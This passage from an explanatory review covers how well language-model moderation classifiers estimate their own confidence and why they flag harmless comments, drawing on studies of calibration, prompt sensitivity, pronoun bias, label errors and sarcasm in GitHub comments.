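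Only the last two resemble forum posts. To check the converted labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from the first six datasets. Both models agreed closely with the labels overall (kappa of 0.89 and 0.87) but less so on Aegis (0.68 and 0.61), so some of the "errors" on Aegis may come from debatable labels.

Each general-purpose model used a fixed JSON format to output either (A) to flag the text or (B) to leave it, along with a confidence rating from 1 to 10. This gave two measures of confidence. The first was the token probability of the chosen letter, computed from the scores of A and B in the same way as for the digits 0 and 1. This probability is always at least 0.5 because the model picks the more likely letter. The second was the confidence rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

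Researchers had already found that a model's scores for its first token can provide more information than its reply. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector called MULI, which passes a user's request to a chatbot without asking for a verdict and uses the scores of all the words that could begin the answer. Words such as "Sorry" score higher after a toxic request, even when the chatbot goes on to comply. A simple classifier trained on these scores caught 42.5% of toxic requests in one dataset at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.3% for the first Llama Guard.

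### Calibration error in ten posts

A model's calibration error is computed by sorting its verdicts into groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are right.

| Group | Confidence in each verdict | Average | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, **0.94**, 0.92 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 = 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Below 0.8 | 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, **0.66**, **0.62** | 0.70 | 3 of 5 = 0.60 | 0.10 |

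The wrong verdicts are in bold. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of posts in each group, which here is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.13. Hu used ten groups rather than two, but the calculation is the same.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for finding mistakes. If a person takes over the two least confident verdicts, both of them wrong, one error remains among the other eight. If the wrong verdicts were instead those with confidence 0.99, 0.78 and 0.74, the calibration error would still be 0.13, but the person would review two correct verdicts and all three errors would remain.

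### Confident in opposite mistakes

The table gives the results for the six general-purpose models.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Share of harmful texts missed | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.166 |
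| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.189 |

Llama errs towards flagging harmless texts, such as a person's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo errs towards passing harmful ones, such as "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. The two GPT models also leaned towards misses: GPT-5.4 mini missed 19% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, and GPT-4.1 mini missed 25% and wrongly flagged 6%.

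All six open models were overconfident, but an average calibration error can hide which texts they were overconfident about. Llama's error was only 0.03 on harmful texts, because it flagged nearly all of them, but 0.73 on harmless texts. OLMo had almost the lowest calibration error in the table, yet it missed more than half of the harmful texts.

Hu also compares the models by a weighted sum of their false alarms and misses, based on how common harmful content is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo has the lowest sum when at most 5% of content is harmful. But the comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. On a forum where 1% of posts are toxic, OLMo would be better than no moderator only if a miss were at least about 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

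The guard models had lower false-alarm rates, between 4% and 19%, and were better calibrated on average, but some missed many harmful texts. Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of them, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed half.

Confidence is harder to define for guard models that name the rules a text breaks. Llama Guard writes "unsafe" followed by category codes, and the probability of each code depends on what the model has already written. To estimate confidence in a code, *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) adds up the probabilities of the likely outputs that contain it. With this method, Llama Guard 3 scored a text that broke a rule above one that didn't 91% of the time on synthetic test data, up from 78%. The method is slow because it has to explore many possible outputs for each text.

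### What rescaling repairs

An operator with some labelled posts can correct much of the overconfidence by temperature scaling. The operator divides both answers' scores by a constant T, as in the ShieldGemma formula, and chooses the T that makes the probabilities fit the labels best. For Gemma the best T was about 6.2, which lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.68. Across the six models, the best T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and calibration error fell to between a third and a sixth of its original size.

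Dividing the logits by T doesn't change any verdict, because a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5. It also keeps the posts in the same order of confidence. So rescaling can't reduce false alarms at the default threshold or help an operator find the model's mistakes.

The corrected probabilities are also accurate only for posts with a similar mix of harmful and harmless content to the benchmark's. Half the texts in Safety-Flag are harmful. A well-calibrated score of 0.9 there means nine harmful texts for every harmless one. On a forum with 99 harmless posts for each toxic one, the same score would mean 9 toxic posts for every 99 harmless ones, or about 8% toxic, even if the posts of each kind were like those in the benchmark. Perspective's scores had the same problem. An operator therefore needs to fit the correction on a sample with the forum's own share of toxic posts, or adjust for the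 difference.

### Sending doubtful posts to people

Hu ranked the verdicts by token probability, set aside the least confident ones as if for human review, and measured the error rate on the rest.

| Model | Error rate, nothing referred | 20% referred | 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
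| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Every model's confidence carries some information, though the amount varies greatly. Referring the least confident texts for review lowers the error rate on the rest, whereas referring texts at random would leave it unchanged on average. Qwen2.5-32B gets 136 of 1,000 texts wrong, and 78 of those are among the 200 it is least confident about. OLMo gets 322 wrong, but only 90 are among its least confident 200. Even with half of the texts under review, OLMo is wrong on about one in four of the rest.

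Reviewing a fifth of all posts would also be a lot of work, since a forum with a million comments would have 200,000 to review. An ordinary forum probably has a larger share of posts that are easy to classify than these datasets do, so an operator might be able to review less than a fifth, but Hu's results can't show how much less.

The stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probability for all six models, but worse at separating wrong labels from right ones. Where token probabilities are available, they are therefore the better signal for choosing which posts to refer. They also did better in the tests by Chegini and colleagues.

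All the tests used a single exchange in English. They don't show whether a model would keep its verdict if a user disputed it.

### The same post under fifteen prompts

A model's confidence score depends on the prompt as well as on the model. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested 15 versions of the same instruction on seven models that accept images. Every version told the model to begin with U for unsafe or S for safe, but some said "Output only U or S" while others allowed a short reason after the letter. They used two datasets: UnsafeBench, which contains images, and HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with written requests.

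The probability of "unsafe" for a single input had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the prompts, averaged over each dataset, so an input could easily score 0.4 under one wording and 0.7 under another. Most of the variation came from paraphrasing the prompt, and much less came from whether the prompt allowed an explanation after the letter. The models were most often wrong on the inputs whose scores varied most.

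Typical single prompts were overconfident, with average confidence 17 to 34 percentage points above accuracy. Weng and colleagues also measured log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily. By that measure, the median prompt did worse in every test than assigning every input a probability of 0.5. It could still rank inputs better than a constant 0.5, which ranks them all equally.

Averaging the scores from all 15 prompts requires no labelled data, and it gave a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Averaging three prompts usually gave more than half of the improvement. With labelled examples, an operator can instead choose one prompt and recalibrate its scores, which takes less compute to run. On new images from the dataset that supplied the labels, the single recalibrated prompt beat a recalibrated average for all seven models. On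 the other dataset, the recalibrated average did better for six of the seven.

Neither method kept the false-alarm rate near its target when the data changed. Thresholds chosen to give a 5% false-alarm rate on UnsafeBench gave 17% to 20% on HoliSafe-Bench with recalibrated scores, and similar rates without recalibration.

### A preference for a letter

The letters that label the answers can matter as much as the instructions. On three of the datasets, Hu swapped the letters so that A meant "do not flag" and B meant "flag". On the Ethics dataset, OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%, and the share of immoral actions it missed fell from 80% to 2%, mostly because it kept answering B. Gemma leaned towards A, and changed from over-flagging to under-flagging on two datasets.

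After the exchange, Llama still flagged too much, but its average false-alarm rate on the three datasets fell from 88% to 37%. Its tendency to flag nearly everything may therefore be partly a preference for the letter A, or for whichever option comes first. Rewording the policy also cut Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%.

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) made the same exchange with general true-or-false questions in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*. The probability of the same answer shifted by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral-7B and 20 for Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4 for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma was the steadiest model on general questions but one of the least steady on moderation, so a model that is steady on one task may not be steady on another.

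Plaud and colleagues assigned the letters at random for each question, so that any bias toward one letter would cancel out over the whole dataset. That makes the overall statistics fairer but doesn't help a user whose post the model flagged. For a single post, an operator could run the prompt with both letter assignments and average the two probabilities, which takes twice the compute.

### When the rule has two meanings

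Better confidence scores can't settle a question that the labeling instruction leaves open. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to label comments toxic (1) or safe (0) that doesn't mention sarcasm. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count and safe if only literal insults do. A model may apply one reading throughout, with nothing in its output to show that the instruction allowed another.

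Suppose the two readings of the rule give different labels for 10% of comments. Any verdict on one of those comments is wrong under one reading, so the error rates under the two readings add up to at least 10%, and the higher one is at least 5%. Collecting more labels from the same model with the same prompt doesn't lower this minimum, because the labels don't show which reading the operator meant, but adding a sentence about sarcasm to the rule does lower it.

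Anahtarci tried to measure such a floor from the probabilities a model gave to each label. Qwen2.5-3B judged 100 synthetic borderline comments, and 29 counted as ambiguous because both labels had a probability of at least 0.20. Subtracting about 12 percentage points to allow for the small sample and halving the rest gave a floor of 8.4%, at 90% confidence. Two control tasks with exact rules gave a floor of zero, as they should.

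A paraphrase of the moderation prompt also gave zero, although the task was no clearer. Under that wording the model put nearly all its probability on one label, so it appeared certain. The floor also depends on the chosen cut-off of 0.20. A cut-off of 0.10 gives a floor of 16%, and a cut-off of 0.40 gives none.

Anahtarci then wrote two possible policies, one covering only explicit abuse and one that included veiled attacks. When applied to new comments, the policies assigned a label that the model had treated as inadmissible in 24% and 36% of cases. The 8.4% therefore describes one small model's uncertainty under one prompt, not how often people would read the rule differently. The argument about two readings still holds, and an operator can apply it more directly by having people label a sample under each reading and counting the disagreements.

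### When the interface hides the probabilities

Some commercial models return only text, without the probabilities of their answer tokens. One is GPT-5.4 mini, a reasoning model, so Hu could record only its verdicts and stated confidence.

An operator can still find out whether a probability is above a chosen threshold if the interface offers logit bias, a setting that adds a constant to a token's score. To test for a threshold t, the operator subtracts ln(t / (1 − t)) from the score of the digit 1 and has the model choose the higher-scoring digit. The model will answer 1 only if the original probability of 1 was at least t. For the comment about the final boss, the digit 0 has a score of 3 and the digit 1 has a score of 2. Testing for a threshold of 0.2 raises the score of 1 to 3.39, so the model answers 1. Testing for 0.3 raises it to only 2.85, so the model answers 0. The probability must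 therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.3, and the true value is 0.27.

Two such calls would be enough to decide whether to remove a post, review it or leave it up. Plaud and colleagues used the method for recalibration, with one call per labelled example and a different random threshold each time. They recovered over 98% of the improvement that temperature scaling achieves with full access to the probabilities. They simulated most of the calls with open models, after checking that 4,000 real calls all gave the expected answer.

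Without logit bias, the operator can ask the model to state its confidence or sample several answers and see how often they agree. In Hu's tests, stated confidence ranked mistakes better than agreement among five samples did for five of the six models, and about equally well for OLMo. Five answers to a yes-or-no question can split in only three ways (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2), so many posts tie.

An operator could also reword the prompt or swap the labels, and refer any post whose verdict changes. This needs no access to probabilities, but it would miss errors the model makes under every wording. Weng and colleagues compared ways of choosing which inputs to refer and found that the spread of scores across prompts usually predicted mistakes less well than how close the average score was to 0.5.

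## Harmless comments flagged as toxic: a test of eleven models

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts in Safety-Flag. The usual explanation for such errors is that models are too sensitive to swear words and slurs. Yuxin Wang and colleagues tested this explanation in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, using comments that people had judged harmless. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled one of these comments, "Yes you are.", as toxic when given no context.

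### Three datasets and two prompts

The harmless comments came from three datasets. IsHate contains posts from several platforms, and annotators checked each post for hate speech. SBIC contains posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, which annotators labeled for offensiveness. Civil Comments contains reader comments from about fifty English-language news sites, with toxicity labels. From Civil Comments, the team used a random sample of 30,000 harmless comments.

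GPT-4o-mini then sorted the comments by whether they contained an explicit insult, slur or profanity. A remark such as "probably don't know what you're talking about" counted as having none. The team also tried word lists, which worked less well.

GPT-4o judged every comment under two prompts. With one, it could answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether the comment was toxic. With the other, it rated the comment's toxicity from 1 to 5, and the team counted 4 and 5 as toxic. The table gives the number of false alarms, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

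| Dataset | Offensive word | Harmless comments | Flagged, yes/no | Flagged, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | Yes | 4,264 | 3,122 (73%) | 2,418 (57%) |
| IsHate | No | 13,605 | 1,080 (8%) | 412 (3%) |
| SBIC | Yes | 6,462 | 2,315 (36%) | 1,165 (18%) |
| SBIC | No | 23,457 | 1,686 (7%) | 556 (2%) |
| Civil Comments | Yes | 1,381 | 674 (49%) | 241 (17%) |
| Civil Comments | No | 28,619 | 1,589 (6%) | 261 (1%) |

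Offensive words raise the false-alarm rate at least fivefold in every dataset. But most harmless comments contain no such word, so even a low rate among these comments produces many false alarms. Wang and colleagues say that roughly half of false alarms contain no offensive word. By their counts, the share is 42% for the yes/no prompt and 24% for the rating prompt across the three datasets, and 70% and 52% in Civil Comments alone.

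The rating prompt reduced total false alarms from 10,466 to 5,053, and false alarms on comments without an offensive word fell by 72%. But much of this reduction depends on the cut-off. If a rating of 3 also counts as toxic, the total rises to 19,294, nearly twice as many as with the yes/no prompt. The stricter cut-off probably also misses more toxic comments, but the experiment included only harmless ones, so it can't show how many.

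### The order of the eleven models

The team tested ten more models on the harmless Civil Comments. Four were commercial (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and six were open (two each from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families). All eleven models had a higher false-alarm rate on comments with offensive words. The commercial models had lower rates than the open ones, and in both groups larger models tended to have lower rates than smaller ones in the same family.

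Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models with more training data tend to be less over-sensitive. That may be right, but a model can also have a low false-alarm rate because it flags few comments of any kind, including toxic ones.

Models with similar overall rates can treat particular words differently. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service flagged slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the targeted group, while GPT-4o was more measured.

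### Sensitive subjects without offensive words

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, had suggested that a comment's subject could cause false alarms. The researchers tested LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5 Turbo on implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility indirectly. They removed every statement that contained profanity, and balanced hateful and harmless statements in each of three datasets. They prompted the models in five ways, asking for yes or no, a choice between A and B, a missing word ("hateful" or "neutral"), yes or no with an explanation, and yes or no with the target of the statement.

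On the Latent Hatred dataset, with the yes/no prompt, Mixtral had a recall of 83% and a precision of 58%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 61% in a balanced set. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a lower recall, 63%, but a false-alarm rate of about 20%. No prompt was consistently best. When the prompt asked for a choice between A and B, Mixtral flagged every statement in SBIC but only 16% of the hateful ones in ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about groups.

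Zhang, He and colleagues attribute the false alarms to harmless statements that combine a vulnerable group with a sensitive subject. Their example is the news item "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports an attack without endorsing it. The harmless statements in ToxiGen lacked this combination, and the models rarely over-flagged them. But the ToxiGen sample was small and generally easier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subject.

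### Explanations that fit any comment

When Wang and colleagues asked GPT why it had flagged certain comments, its explanations followed a template. The explanation for "Can you read?" was that the writer probably intended to belittle or mock someone's understanding. For "I hope you have no children in school." it was that the writer was probably trying to insult or belittle someone's parenting or intelligence. Neither explanation identifies what in the comment led to the flag.

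The prompt partly explains this. It required an explanation of why the comment was toxic, which ruled out the answer that it wasn't, and its worked example used the pattern "is toxic because it was very likely made by". A neutral request might have produced more varied explanations, but even those might not have described how the model reached its verdict. A record of the model's reasoning isn't always available either. The GPT-5 reply mentioned earlier contained none.

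### Asking the model to imagine the speaker

The team therefore used an indirect method, inspired by psychological tests that look for associations people don't report. It covered GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B, and worked as follows:

1. **Collect false alarms.** For each model, the team gathered up to 5,000 harmless Civil Comments that the model had flagged. All were shorter than ten words and contained no offensive word.
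2. **Generate a scene.** The same model wrote who was most likely to have made the comment, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better.", GPT-4 Turbo suggested a participant in a heated online forum debate.
3. **Extract topics.** Software grouped the words of the scenes into topics, and GPT-4o named them. This gave 17 topics, such as politics, conspiracy and education. The team added eight more on race, gender and the two main US parties.
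4. **Compare the scene with the comment.** Another program converted the comment, the scene and each topic's keywords into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then measured how close the comment and the scene each were to the topic.

The team summarised the results for each topic in an amplification index:

index = share of scenes closer to the topic than the comment was − share of scenes further from it

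If 700 of 1,000 scenes are closer to politics than the original comments and 300 are further away, the index is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which means the model has usually added politics to the scene.

A model might add politics to any comment, flagged or not. So the team repeated the procedure with 5,000 harmless comments that each model had correctly passed, and subtracted the index for these comments from the index for the flagged ones. If the index for the passed comments were 0.1, the contrast in this example would be 0.3.

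Politics, debate and conspiracy had strong positive contrasts in all three models, while education had a negative one. Race and gender showed little contrast. Republicans were more strongly linked to false alarms than Democrats were. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer false alarms than the other two models but added topics to its scenes more strongly. Wang and colleagues interpret this as sharper stereotyping in a more advanced model.

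These results have three limitations. The 17 topics came from scenes written for false alarms, so positive contrasts on most of them were to be expected. The prompt's three examples involved a politician, a sports show and a work meeting, which may have influenced the scenes. Each model wrote scenes for its own false alarms, so GPT-4 Turbo's stronger associations may reflect which comments it got wrong.

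A scene that a model writes after its verdict doesn't prove what caused the verdict. A sharp tone could lead the model both to flag a comment and to write a scene about a political argument, even if that political setting had no effect on the flag.

### Adding a topic to the comment

A further experiment tested cause more directly by adding an introduction to each harmless comment and asking for a new verdict. The political introduction was "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented:". Others attributed the comment to a Democrat, a Republican or a colleague in a discussion about the workplace, and the neutral one to "someone" discussing "something". The table gives the false-alarm rates. The published standard errors imply about 5,000 comments per test.

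| Speaker in the introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone (neutral) | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| A politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| A colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| A Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| A Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The political introduction raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's false alarms from about 49 to 94, far more than chance would explain. GPT-4 Turbo's rose from about 30 to 43 and Llama's from 278 to 308. Those two increases could be due to chance if each run is treated as a separate sample, though comparing the verdicts comment by comment would be a more sensitive test. All three models made more false alarms for a Republican speaker than for a Democrat, but only GPT-3.5 Turbo's difference was large.

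So an introduction can change the verdict on the same words, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the political introduction changed the speaker as well as the topic, so the effect may come from the word "politician". The reference labels are also less reliable, because annotators judged the comments without the introductions and might have found some more hostile coming from a politician. The changes are also small. Even if politics raises the false-alarm rate, it explains only a small part of Llama's errors, since the rate was already 5.56% with the neutral introduction.

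### The effect of "you"

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance found that newer models often treat addressing someone as a sign of toxicity. For example, the comment "Yes you are." addresses someone but has no obvious topic. They tested two current commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five open ones on Civil Comments, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic.

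Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. An individual human rater, measured against the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%. Long comments contain more of these words, but the pattern also held among comments of similar length.

Yue and Vance then changed the pronouns. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among clearly harmless replies at least two levels down in a discussion, replacing "you" lowered Haiku's false-alarm rate from 28.4% to 19.5% and Sonnet's from 33.6% to 21.9%. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments raised the rates. The choice of pronoun therefore causes some false alarms, though most of the flagged replies would have been flagged without "you".

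This may also explain some of the topic results. "Silence would suit you better", "Can you read?" and "I hope you have no children in school" all contain "you". A remark addressed to someone sounds like part of an argument, so a model might well infer a debate around it. Wang and colleagues didn't test pronouns, so this is a guess.

A finer scale didn't remove the bias. Yue and Vance had the Claude models rate comments from 0 to 100, used token probabilities for the open models, and set each model's threshold so that it flagged as many comments as the human raters had. All seven models still flagged harmless comments containing at least four such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as harmless comments containing none. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but users who reply directly to others still receive a disproportionate share.

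The bias also makes discussions seem to grow more toxic as they continue, because replies deeper in a thread address someone more often. Toxicity fell slightly with each level of reply according to the human raters but rose according to Haiku, and the gap between the two trends was about 1.2 percentage points per level. Asking a yes/no question only reduced the gap to 0.9 points. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself widened the gap by 0.26 points, and letting it reason at length widened the gap by 0.83. Showing Haiku the comment being answered didn't help.

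*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20,000 Civil Comments. Both models had a recall of 92%, but their accuracy was only 76% and 77%. Under a narrower rule that covered only prominent offensive wording and exempted mild, joking or quoted words, accuracy was 63% for GPT-5.2 and 57% for Gemini, and most errors were false alarms. Under a rule about harmful intent, the models missed most of the violations, with a recall of 33% and 25%. The reference labels for these two rules came from scores assigned by GPT-4.1, although the majority view of five human annotators matched them on more than 80% of a small sample for both rules.

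### When the label may be wrong

Some of these false alarms may not be errors. "Silence would suit you better" is at least rude, and another of GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms refers to "knuckle dragging hunters". Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes disrespectful comments, so a reasonable person might flag both.

A dataset's labels can also cover a different category from the prompt. IsHate's annotators looked for hate speech, but the prompt was about toxicity, so GPT-4o could correctly flag a personal insult and still be marked wrong. This probably accounts for part of the 73% rate on IsHate comments with offensive words. Yue and Vance measured the effect on posts from Gab, a social network. Haiku flagged 37.5% of the posts without a hate speech label when the prompt was about toxicity, and 12.6% when it was about hate speech.

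Annotators also make mistakes. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a specialised classifier's output differed from the label on 597 of 1,922 posts in HateXplain, a widely used dataset. Two researchers reviewed those posts and found problems with 335 of the labels. For example, some derogatory posts about identity groups were labelled "normal". The review covered only posts where the classifier's output and the label differed, so it doesn't show how often the two matched but were both wrong. A problematic label also doesn't mean that the classifier was right.

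Other evidence suggests that the errors come from the models. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants without seeing the original labels. The expert agreed with the majority of the original annotators on 88% of the comments and with a Qwen model on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen, the model had labelled the comment hostile and the expert had not. The expert's notes suggest this was partly because the model treated ambiguous comments as being about immigrants when nothing in the text indicated this.

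Label errors can't explain the effect of "you" either. For 73% of the harmless comments in Yue and Vance's data, no rater had marked the comment as toxic or as any specific kind of toxic, such as an insult. Even among these, Haiku's false-alarm rate rose from 8% without a second-person word to 43% with four or more. The raters also don't seem to have missed toxicity because they lacked context. A separate group who also saw the preceding comment called only 1.2% of a sample of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters.

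An operator can run a similar check by asking people to relabel a mix of flagged and unflagged posts without seeing the model's decisions. Reviewing only the flagged posts would reveal some wrong labels that make the model look more or less accurate than it is, but not the toxic posts that both the model and the original annotators missed.

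## Sarcasm and self-deprecation: when the words and the intent differ

A sarcastic comment means something different from what it literally says, often the opposite. A model may therefore miss an insult phrased as praise, or flag affection phrased as abuse. Self-deprecation is worded like an insult, but the target is the speaker.

### Three comments, one digit

Here are three invented comments from the game forum:

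> 1. "Thanks for joining our team. The other side couldn't have won without you."
> 2. "I hate you, you disgusting little goblin. Three wins in a row!"
> 3. "I'm the dumbest player on this server. I just blew myself up again."

The first example is an insult in polite words. It contains no slang or disguised spelling, so the deciphering step has nothing to restore. The model has to infer that a teammate who helps the other side win has played badly. If it takes the thanks literally, it will answer 0 and miss the insult.

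The second message is a player congratulating a friend, though a beaten opponent could write the same words and mean them. The prompt includes neither the players' relationship nor their earlier messages. A model that relies on "hate" and "disgusting" will answer 1, a false alarm.

A model can fully understand the third comment and still answer 1, because the forum's rule counts a comment as toxic if it insults or demeans "a person", and the speaker is a person. The intent taxonomy includes self-deprecation, but the prompt doesn't assign it a digit. The Mouse prompt avoids this problem by listing self-deprecation as non-toxic. The forum could do much the same by changing "a person" to "another person".

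If the model labels the third comment 1, the operator can't tell whether it mistook the target or applied the rule too literally. A model can also misread a comment and still give the right label. Someone who has just burnt dinner might write "I'm a brilliant cook", which is harmless whether or not the model notices the sarcasm. A test of how well models recognise sarcasm therefore doesn't measure how often they give sarcastic comments the wrong toxicity label.

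### ChatGPT on GitHub

In *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub*, Mishra and Chatterjee (2023) tested toxicity labels on 1,597 comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The comments, 102 of them toxic, came from discussions that projects had locked as "too heated".

They tried 15 prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported results for three, each at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. (A higher temperature makes the output more varied.) They got the best result at 0.2, with a prompt that asked whether a "software developer conversation" contained any toxicity and requested a yes or no answer. The prompt didn't define toxicity or mention sarcasm.

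At the same temperature, a prompt with a definition and four levels of toxicity had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.64 for the simple question. The scoring may explain part of the gap. Mishra and Chatterjee counted the level "Slightly Toxic or hard to say" as toxic, so even an uncertain answer counted as flagging the comment.

With the best prompt, the model caught 96 of the 102 toxic comments (recall 0.94) but also flagged 100 that the annotators had labelled harmless (precision 0.49). Mishra and Chatterjee sorted the 106 errors by hand.

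| Kind of error | Count |
|---|---|
| Mistake in the dataset's label | 46 |
| No explicit offensive language | 23 |
| Sarcasm or irony | 16 |
| Subtle toxicity, such as arrogance | 6 |
| Reply without a yes or no | 6 |
| Meaning that depends on context | 5 |
| Long or complex wording | 4 |

The largest group is the 46 annotator errors. Since the model missed only six comments, at least 40 of these errors must be among the 100 false alarms. Counting those 40 as correct flags would raise precision to about 0.7.

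The next two groups are false alarms. One of the 23 comments without offensive words was "You have nobody to blame but yourself," addressed to a user. The category is defined by the absence of offensive words, so it doesn't explain why the model flagged these comments.

The 16 sarcastic comments are cases where the model and the annotators disagreed about toxicity, and the model may have recognised the sarcasm in some of them. In the published example, the writer thanks someone for ruining a game world. Mishra and Chatterjee describe the model's toxic label as a misinterpretation, but a model that took the thanks literally would have had little reason to flag the comment. The model may well have recognised the sarcasm and found the complaint behind it toxic, while the annotators found it acceptable.

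The misses mostly involved arrogance or passive aggression, and insults disguised as praise don't appear as a category among them. The data included only 102 toxic comments, so there may have been few such insults to miss.

### Code reviews: high accuracy, low recall

Later models made the opposite error on similar material. *Combating Toxic Language* (Zhuo, Yang and Peng, 2025) tested three of them on 19,651 comments from code reviews and programmers' chats, about 19% of which were toxic. The prompt told the model to answer "Yes" if any part of the comment contained rude, offensive or disrespectful language, and "No" otherwise.

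| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 20% | 3% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.85 | 40% | 4% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.84 | 54% | 9% | 0.56 |

A program that always answered "No" would have an accuracy of about 0.81, so Gemini's 0.85 is only a small improvement. Gemini missed 60% of the toxic comments. ToxiCR, a classifier trained on comments of this kind, had an accuracy of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.89.

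Adding three toxic and three harmless examples to the prompt lowered accuracy for all three models. Gemini's recall rose to 55%, but its false-alarm rate jumped from 4% to 28%. The examples came from a different set of GitHub comments, so they may not have reflected how the comments in this test were labeled.

Some of the misses depend on how the annotators defined toxicity. All three models passed a comment containing "confused the hell out of me". Most people would probably consider it harmless, but the annotation rules counted any swearing as toxic.

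The same rules exempted people who call themselves or their own work "dumb" or "stupid", because programmers often do this when admitting a mistake. The models' prompt didn't include the exemption. All three models also passed the comment "yeah that sucked, fixed. Done." This could be a programmer dismissing their own code, in which case the models' answer was arguably better than the label. Zhuo and colleagues don't report separate error rates for self-deprecating comments.

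*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) also found that a newer model flagged too little. The 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super passed all 696 harmless conversations in the test but missed 101 of the 202 toxic ones. The GitHub studies used different prompts and data, so they don't show that models in general have become more lenient. Training on this kind of text doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on code-review comments. It had an F1 of 0.97, but its remaining errors included mockery and passive aggression.

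Rahman and colleagues looked for a way to send difficult cases to human reviewers. They had a smaller model label each conversation and score it from 0 to 10 on eight properties, including hostility towards people, hostility towards code or procedures, and subtle criticism. A second program used these scores to choose 80 of the 898 conversations for review, and those 80 contained 69% of the model's errors. Scores for rising tension and subtle criticism were the most useful. The model's stated confidence, collected with a separate prompt, identified only 14% of the errors even at its best threshold.

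### Harmless sarcasm and hateful sarcasm

*SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) compares how the same model treats sarcastic and plain comments, which neither the GitHub nor the code-review data show. It uses 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site. Three annotators labelled each entry for hate speech and, separately, for sarcasm. In one harmless sarcastic entry, the writer answers the question of whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world by naming minibus and taxi drivers.

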